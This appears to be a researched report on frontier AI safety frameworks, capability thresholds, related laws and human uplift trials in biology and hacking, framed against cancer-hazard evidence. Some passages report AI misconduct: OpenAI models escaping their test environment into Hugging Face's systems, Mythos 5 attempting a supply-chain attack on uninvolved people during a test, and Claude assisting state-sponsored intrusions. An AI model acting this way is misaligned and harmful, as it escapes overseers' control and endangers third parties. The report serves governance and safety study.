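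According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy went further by committing Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, it could leave the field to less careful ones and make the world less safe.

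The company still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research: if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong protections that it has not yet matched. It may also pause in other cases. The argument about competition is plausible, but it means the company no longer commits to stop after a dangerous test result if its rivals carry on.

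OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about a model, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. How well this process works depends partly on the people who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

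Google DeepMind's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it tests for early signs that a model is approaching one, then analyses the model's abilities more fully and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Version 2.0 of its policy, from February 2025, allowed general release of a model at a critical level only after an internal governance body had accepted the case for its safety. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, which allows a modest response to moderate evidence. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that these levels lead to assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level.

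### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's highest capability level for cybersecurity, "Critical", applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that early tests and expert assessments of Astra meant it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

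OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new security requirements. Other work on the model continued. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, by a standard that OpenAI itself writes. The company had not yet decided that Astra was at that level.

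By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

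In tests led by experts, Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. It combined some of them into an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. These tests came much closer to the real danger than a biology test can, because Astra attacked real software. They did not measure how often criminals would succeed with the model once its safeguards were in place.

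OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Other users got a model that refused more requests. In OpenAI's tests with known types of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI intended further monitoring to catch some of the rest. It expected these protections to interrupt some legitimate work.

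Astra's test results were only one reason OpenAI slowed down that summer. During earlier security tests, other OpenAI models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that no one had told them to attack the company. After this incident and the first results on Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of the restrictions therefore followed from actual harm, not just from results on proxy tasks.

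OpenAI also found that its 2025 framework no longer covered enough, because a model can do damage during training, before anyone decides whether to release it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this.

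Anthropic has also limited access to a model because of its hacking ability, although its policy has no threshold for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, after the model had found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Without a written threshold, outsiders have no standard by which to judge such a decision.

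### Laws that act on capability

Governments have started to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

The EU code, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk, at least partly in terms of what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels are acceptable. Their decision must include a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, they must act to reduce it, for instance by restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market. The companies still choose most of the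 tests and thresholds.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework, but the law does not specify which test result should stop a release.

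The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but training compute is an unreliable sign of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. A very capable model could therefore fall outside the law's definition.

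New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act closer to California's law.

A proposed federal law would restrict capability directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban based on precursors may cover existing systems, as the article's title suggests. The bill has not become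 law.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

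Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens, its perplexity is 4. This means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

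A company can calculate perplexity during training, long before the model is ready for release, and without experts designing a separate task for every danger. But perplexity is a poor guide to any particular danger. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they know about viruses, and further training could make one of them much better at using that knowledge. The companies would also have to agree on the text and account for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

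Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

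## Do capability tests predict what people can do with a model?

Most capability tests examine a model by itself, although the danger usually comes from a person using it. Researchers have most closely compared what models can do alone with what people can do with them in biology. Novices answer difficult biology questions much better with a model than with the internet alone, but in the only large laboratory trial, novices with a model were no more likely to complete the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group succeeded that it could have missed a substantial benefit.

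### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers and researchers often use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems that arise in virology experiments. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones.

Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false, and ten allow 1,024. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on this test, even on questions in their own specialties.

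Later models have moved further ahead. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model).

These scores are good evidence that the models know a lot of practical virology, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do with that knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions on such tests in precise technical language. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

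Test questions can also be tidier than real laboratory results. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that uses raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. But a test can make a model look less capable than it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a model can do more with software that lets it plan and use other tools than it can alone.

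### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is actually an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

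| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A DNA-related coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The models helped novices on every set except Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues had given all the novices the scientific paper they needed for that set, so a model could not help by finding it. This suggests that uplift depends partly on how hard the information is to find without a model.

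Novices using models beat experts without them on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. Testing the models alone would have overstated what these novices achieved, though not what more skilful users might achieve.

The novices were also overconfident, even with models. Among participants who were completely sure of an answer, those with models scored about 45% and those without scored 35%. Someone who acted on the model-assisted answers in a laboratory would still waste much of their effort.

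Only ten of the study's 57 participants did all the written and multiple-choice tests. Those ten alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 did coding tasks under one condition. Some participants had tested language models before, which may have made them better than ordinary novices at using the models. A few found some of the questions online. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on the VCT.

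About 90% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, so the uplift did not depend on versions with the safeguards removed.

### Planning an attack on paper

Planning a whole attack is closer to the real danger than answering separate questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

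Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to the decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections. The groups were so small that one or two unusually good planners can change the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to state what a small trial lacks the statistical power to show.

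Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists, one on virology protocols and the other on catastrophic biological scenarios. *Section 2* reports that protocols from participants who used Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.5. Participants with only internet access averaged 11.6, according to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*.

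The gap between the internet-only group and every group with a model is large. The gaps between models are harder to interpret, since participants using Opus 4.5 did better than those using its successor, perhaps because of who took part. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Reducing the number of critical failures does not necessarily raise the chance of success. A protocol with four fatal mistakes fails just as one with 12 does, so average scores could improve for several generations of models before anyone's plan would work. But a real attacker could try a plan, see it fail and ask the model why, and grading written plans does not account for this.

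Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

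### Two trials in the laboratory

A person can have a good plan but lack the skill to carry it out. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Testing whether a model can replace this knowledge requires a real laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

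This difference could easily be luck. If four of the ten people were going to succeed whichever group they were in, chance would put at least three of them in the model group 26% of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person with the model then succeeded, but the paper gives inconsistent totals for the internet-only group. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the internet-only group look more capable than it was.

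Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching the participants. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio kept telling people to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its long answers sometimes slowed people down.

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions and nobody to ask for help.

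The tasks represented parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Three were "core" tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered the main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

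| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people with models finished all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The models seem to have helped more with partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without them.

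### Why the result is inconclusive

The main comparison depends on nine people. If everyone had a 6% chance of finishing and the models made no difference, a group of 77 would produce three to seven finishers in about three trials out of four, and fewer or more in the rest. If a model raised that chance to 10%, this random variation could hide the improvement.

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, much higher than the rates they observed. At the success rate observed in the internet-only group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

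The results still place a rough upper limit on the effect. On the main measure, the success rate of the group with models was 0.79 times that of the group without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models reducing novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, but not with a fivefold increase.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that having an AI model made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They estimated a probability of about 86% that the AI models helped at all.

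This is the best available estimate of laboratory uplift from models of that period, but Hong and colleagues devised the analysis after the trial. The estimate is also for success at a single task, and small gains can compound over a sequence of tasks. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.2 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 1.7 times as likely to succeed (1.2³ = 1.728).

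Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They recommend that researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase, and then test whether the data rule it out. The Active Site result is fairly reassuring if that threshold is a fivefold increase, but it would tell a government worried about a doubling much less.

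### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Better models may not help the novices much if lack of manual skill held them back, but the trial's result may already be out of date if the problem was bad advice from the models.

Some evidence suggests that participants were held back by a lack of lab skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. But many used the models in a limited way, and despite four hours of training, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their cells.

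In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice mattered more than the original analysis had suggested. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right materials and method. A person can make these choices entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

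In the model group, 29 people tried a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis instead divided the 12 by the 56 people it counted as having requested the right materials. This gave a success rate of 21%, which made the manual work seem to be the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

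The reanalysis does not establish how many of the others would have succeeded with good advice, since they might also have made mistakes in the manual work. But it weakens the claim that inexperience protects against misuse. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the same organisation, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected novices to find difficult, but few people in either group managed the later tasks.

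### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They included 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

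| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. But their two median predictions imply that models would make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

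The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. It was 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did. So they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double their original estimate of the risk.

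The forecasters did not expect such an uplift soon. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of people with models would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. They had just been too optimistic about the models, so they may have overcorrected.

### The wrong people and the wrong models?

Some critics argue that novices are the wrong people to test. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior researcher in biological defence probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. A person with some training knows what to ask a model and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so models may help experts years before they help beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift depends on what users already know, and that experts may use AI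 to work in neighbouring fields.

Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 people with doctorates in biology would include, on average, only 0.2. On these invented numbers, experts would be the greater danger only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible if a novice has almost no chance of succeeding, but a model that helps novices would raise that chance. Both groups are therefore worth testing, but no published trial appears to have measured how much models help experts in a laboratory.

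In an article for METR, one of the Active Site trial's authors accepts part of the criticism. The trial covered only one threat, and trials with expert teams will be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the two results.

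Trials are also too slow to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site ran its trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people over a year. The METR article proposes a large trial every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything useful. No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026.

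Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from test scores by collecting the results of many human trials and estimating how much uplift usually accompanies a given rise in each score. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and run a trial only if the estimate looked alarming. There have been too few laboratory trials to do this reliably. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant that will pay for research on how test scores relate to real laboratory ability.

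Researchers have also not agreed on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that RAND counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, while Britain's AI Security Institute uses the term "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI to cause harm. Results from different organisations may therefore not be comparable.

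### Persuasion

Researchers can study persuasion more directly than biological weapons because they can ethically let a model try to change people's minds about ordinary political questions. But a result from one setting may not hold in another.

In an experiment, a chatbot might openly argue against people's views on an economic policy in a single conversation. A company or government that wanted to manipulate the public might instead have the chatbot argue covertly, over many weeks, whenever the policy came up. People might resist these arguments less because they did not notice them, but they would also hear few of them if the policy seldom came up.

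A large shift in opinion after the open conversation would show that the model can persuade people, but researchers would have to test separately how well the covert campaign would work. Even the open conversation might have less effect outside an experiment, where people can stop reading.

### Hacking

Scores on hacking tests, which can use real software, have risen quickly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of software flaws, and that the later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

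Safeguards also affect what an ordinary user can do with a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so on hacking tests it scores about as well as that weaker model. A test with the safeguards on measures what most users can get from the product. Testers can turn the safeguards off to measure what someone could do after evading them or stealing the model.

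Unlike AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted hacking also has a record of actual misuse. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, but it sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

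A recorded case of misuse confirms that people can use a model's hacking ability to cause harm, which a test score alone cannot do. But it does not measure uplift, because there is no control group. The state-sponsored group that used Claude might have broken into the same organisations without it, but more slowly or with more staff. Reports of misuse also depend on what developers notice on their own services, so they provide little information about attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers. A model with no recorded misuse may therefore still have helped an attacker.

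## Where does the comparison between animal tests and capability tests hold, and where does it fail?

Researchers use both animal tests and capability tests to get early warning of a harm that they cannot ethically produce. The comparison is weaker when judging what a positive result means for people. Rats and people develop cancer through much of the same biology, but apart from the subject, a model answering questions about viruses has little in common with an attacker releasing a virus.

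### Matching the streams of evidence

To apply IARC's approach to AI, one has to decide what corresponds to a human study, an animal experiment and a biological marker. For misuse, the closest matches are:

| Evidence about cancer | Evidence about AI | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in exposed people | Recorded misuse | Reports of misuse rarely have a comparison group |
| Cancer in animals | Tests of a model by itself | Many tests involve no harm, even to a substitute |
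| Biological markers in exposed people | Uplift trials with safe outcomes | Nobody has linked the safe outcomes to real attacks |

Recorded misuse of AI models corresponds to cancer in people because both are actual harm outside an experiment. In both cases, the cause can be uncertain. Hackers who used a model might have broken in without it, just as a factory worker with lung cancer might have got it from smoking.

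An epidemiologist could object that a list of incidents is not a study, because it has no comparison group. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that misuse incidents have "grown precipitously", particularly cyberattacks, fake nude images and other sexual abuse material. But more people use AI than before, and nobody knows how many of the cyberattacks would have happened without it.

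A single case of misuse can still be more informative than a single case of cancer. Doctors can seldom tell what caused a particular tumour, but a developer may find in its logs that a model wrote the code for a computer break-in. With fake nude images the cause is clear, because the model makes the image. Records of misuse are therefore good evidence that a model was involved in a harm, but it is usually hard to tell from them how much difference the model made.

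Tests of a model by itself resemble animal experiments because researchers control the conditions. They can run a model with and without a tool, repeat the test many times, and be fairly sure what caused any difference. They also have an advantage over toxicologists because, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, researchers can compare a model with an identical copy of itself. In both fields, the uncertain step is judging whether the result applies to people.

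This match is imperfect because a rat in a cancer experiment gets cancer, while a model that passes a virology test has harmed nothing. Passing a written test is more like a laboratory finding that a chemical damages DNA in bacteria, which IARC counts as evidence on mechanisms. But some tests come much closer to an animal experiment. In one, GPT-6 Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser, carrying out a real attack on a substitute victim.

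The two kinds of test also leave out different people. An animal test uses a rat in place of the person who might be harmed, while most capability tests leave out the attacker and include nothing to represent the attacker's skill, patience or mistakes.

Uplift trials give real people the real model and measure a safe outcome that resembles a step towards harm, such as producing a harmless virus. Similarly, biologists look for damaged DNA in exposed workers without waiting for tumours. IARC gives such markers enough weight that strong evidence from exposed people, combined with sufficient animal evidence, can put an agent in Group 1.

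Uplift trials do not deserve the same weight as IARC's key characteristics of carcinogens. Scientists derived that list from agents already known to cause cancer in people, so they have an empirical reason to take those markers seriously. AI researchers have no collection of models known to have caused biological attacks, so they cannot check which early signs such models share. However, researchers running an uplift trial can assign people to groups at random, which they cannot do when studying workers exposed to a suspected carcinogen. A good trial can therefore provide stronger evidence of what caused a change than most studies of exposed workers, but it provides less evidence about whether the change leads to harm.

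Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model on the same tasks. This would measure uplift and also show how well tests of a model alone predict what its users achieve. Cancer researchers get similar information from results for the same chemical in animals and in people.

### Substitutes, early warnings and replication

Both fields use substitutes because direct experiments would be unethical, but for somewhat different reasons. A volunteer who took a suspected carcinogen would mainly endanger their own health, while volunteers who made a biological weapon would endanger everyone else, so their consent would not make the experiment acceptable. AI researchers are therefore even less likely than cancer researchers to be able to replace their substitutes with a direct experiment.

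Both kinds of test can be positive before anyone has seen harm, and AI developers test models before release to get this warning. But acting on the warning makes it harder to tell whether it was correct. When a developer blocks dangerous answers and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to matter.

Many suspected carcinogens stayed in use for decades, and human studies eventually confirmed some of them. A developer may replace an AI model before researchers can collect comparable evidence. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with a chemical that manufacturers withdraw early.

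Replication matters in both fields, and IARC normally requires it before calling animal evidence sufficient. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) calls a result reproducible in a narrow sense if repeating the method gives statistically similar numbers, and in a broader sense if different experimental setups lead to the same conclusion.

Running the same benchmark twice is replication only in a narrow sense. Testing a second species is more like having a different team test the same ability with different tasks and software. For biological weapons, this might mean one set of written questions, one test using raw laboratory data and one trial with people. Three sets of written questions would provide less evidence, because they could all share the same flaw, such as phrasing that only an expert would use.

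A test may measure the wrong thing even if its results are well replicated. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which examines how consistently benchmarks rank AI agents, warns that "a benchmark can be reliable but invalid" and recommends checking scores against an outside criterion. It also finds that reliability drops when the models on a leaderboard have similar abilities, even if the benchmark is well designed. This matters less for restricting models than for choosing the best one, because if five models all score far above human experts on a dangerous task, a regulator may not need to know which ranks first.

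### Shared biology and shared subject matter

Rat and human cells copy DNA, repair it and divide in similar ways, so a chemical that disrupts these processes in rats may well disrupt them in people. IARC relies on this similarity when it counts animal tumours as evidence about people.

Nothing comparable connects a benchmark to an attack. A question about growing cells covers some of the same material as a weapons project, but the project also requires money, equipment, practical skill and secrecy. A model could do well on every question and still be of little use to someone who lacks one of these.

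Schulz and Scheuber describe a related problem in psychiatry. Some researchers have given language models stories of traumatic events, recorded higher scores on an anxiety questionnaire, and suggested trying out psychological treatments on such models. The usual comparison is with animal models, such as the use of rats to study depression. A rat that has received shocks it could not escape may later fail to escape shocks it could. But unlike the rat, a language model has learned from many texts how distressed people answer questionnaires, so it can produce the expected answers without any process that resembles anxiety. None of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited had ruled this out.

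This objection is less damaging for capability tests, because correct instructions help an attacker whether they come from understanding or from memory. The difference matters when a project runs into a problem that no published text describes. A model that had memorised answers would then be less useful than its score suggested.

Researchers can make either kind of test more realistic. They sometimes implant human cells in mice to study viruses that normally infect only people. AI testers can give a model raw laboratory data instead of tidy questions, or real software to attack instead of an artificial target. This works best for hacking, where the test can be nearly the same as a real attack.

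Researchers can also check how far a proxy's results extend. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along a common set of dimensions and calculating how similar they are. Researchers would then test whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks with a given similarity to it, before applying the result to the dangerous task. As an example of an acceptable standard, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance.

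That is a modest standard for decisions about weapons. A proxy with an R² of 0.25 would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 13% compared with always guessing the average (1 − √0.75 ≈ 0.134). It would also remain untested whether results on safe tasks carry over to a real attack. Cancer researchers, by contrast, could count how many known human carcinogens had caused tumours in animals.

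### Harm that depends on a person's intentions

Benzene can cause leukaemia regardless of intent, but misuse of an AI model requires a person who wants to do harm. This makes the absence of recorded harm harder to interpret for AI models than for chemicals. In a study of 100,000 workers exposed to a chemical, every worker provides some information about whether it causes cancer. A model might have 100,000 users and no would-be attackers, in which case their harmless use would provide almost no evidence of what an attacker could do with the model.

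Attackers also choose which model they use. They will probably look for a capable one with weak safeguards, and they can switch if a model refuses to help. Doubling the number of ordinary users therefore need not double the risk, whereas doubling the number of people exposed to the same amount of a carcinogen would roughly double the expected number of cancers.

These differences mainly affect risk. A carcinogen in a sealed drum is still a hazard, and so is a dangerous model that nobody currently wants to misuse.

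AI can also cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. Harm of this kind depends on how the model behaves as well as on what it can do, so a test that measures only ability will miss part of the hazard.

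### Weak tests and peak performance

Rodent studies tend to overstate the danger of ordinary exposure because they use high doses. Capability tests often understate the danger, because a model may do much better with clearer instructions, better software or more time. Vaccaro and colleagues list several changes that could increase uplift after a test, including further training on a specialised subject, more computing power for each answer, and practice that teaches users to get better help.

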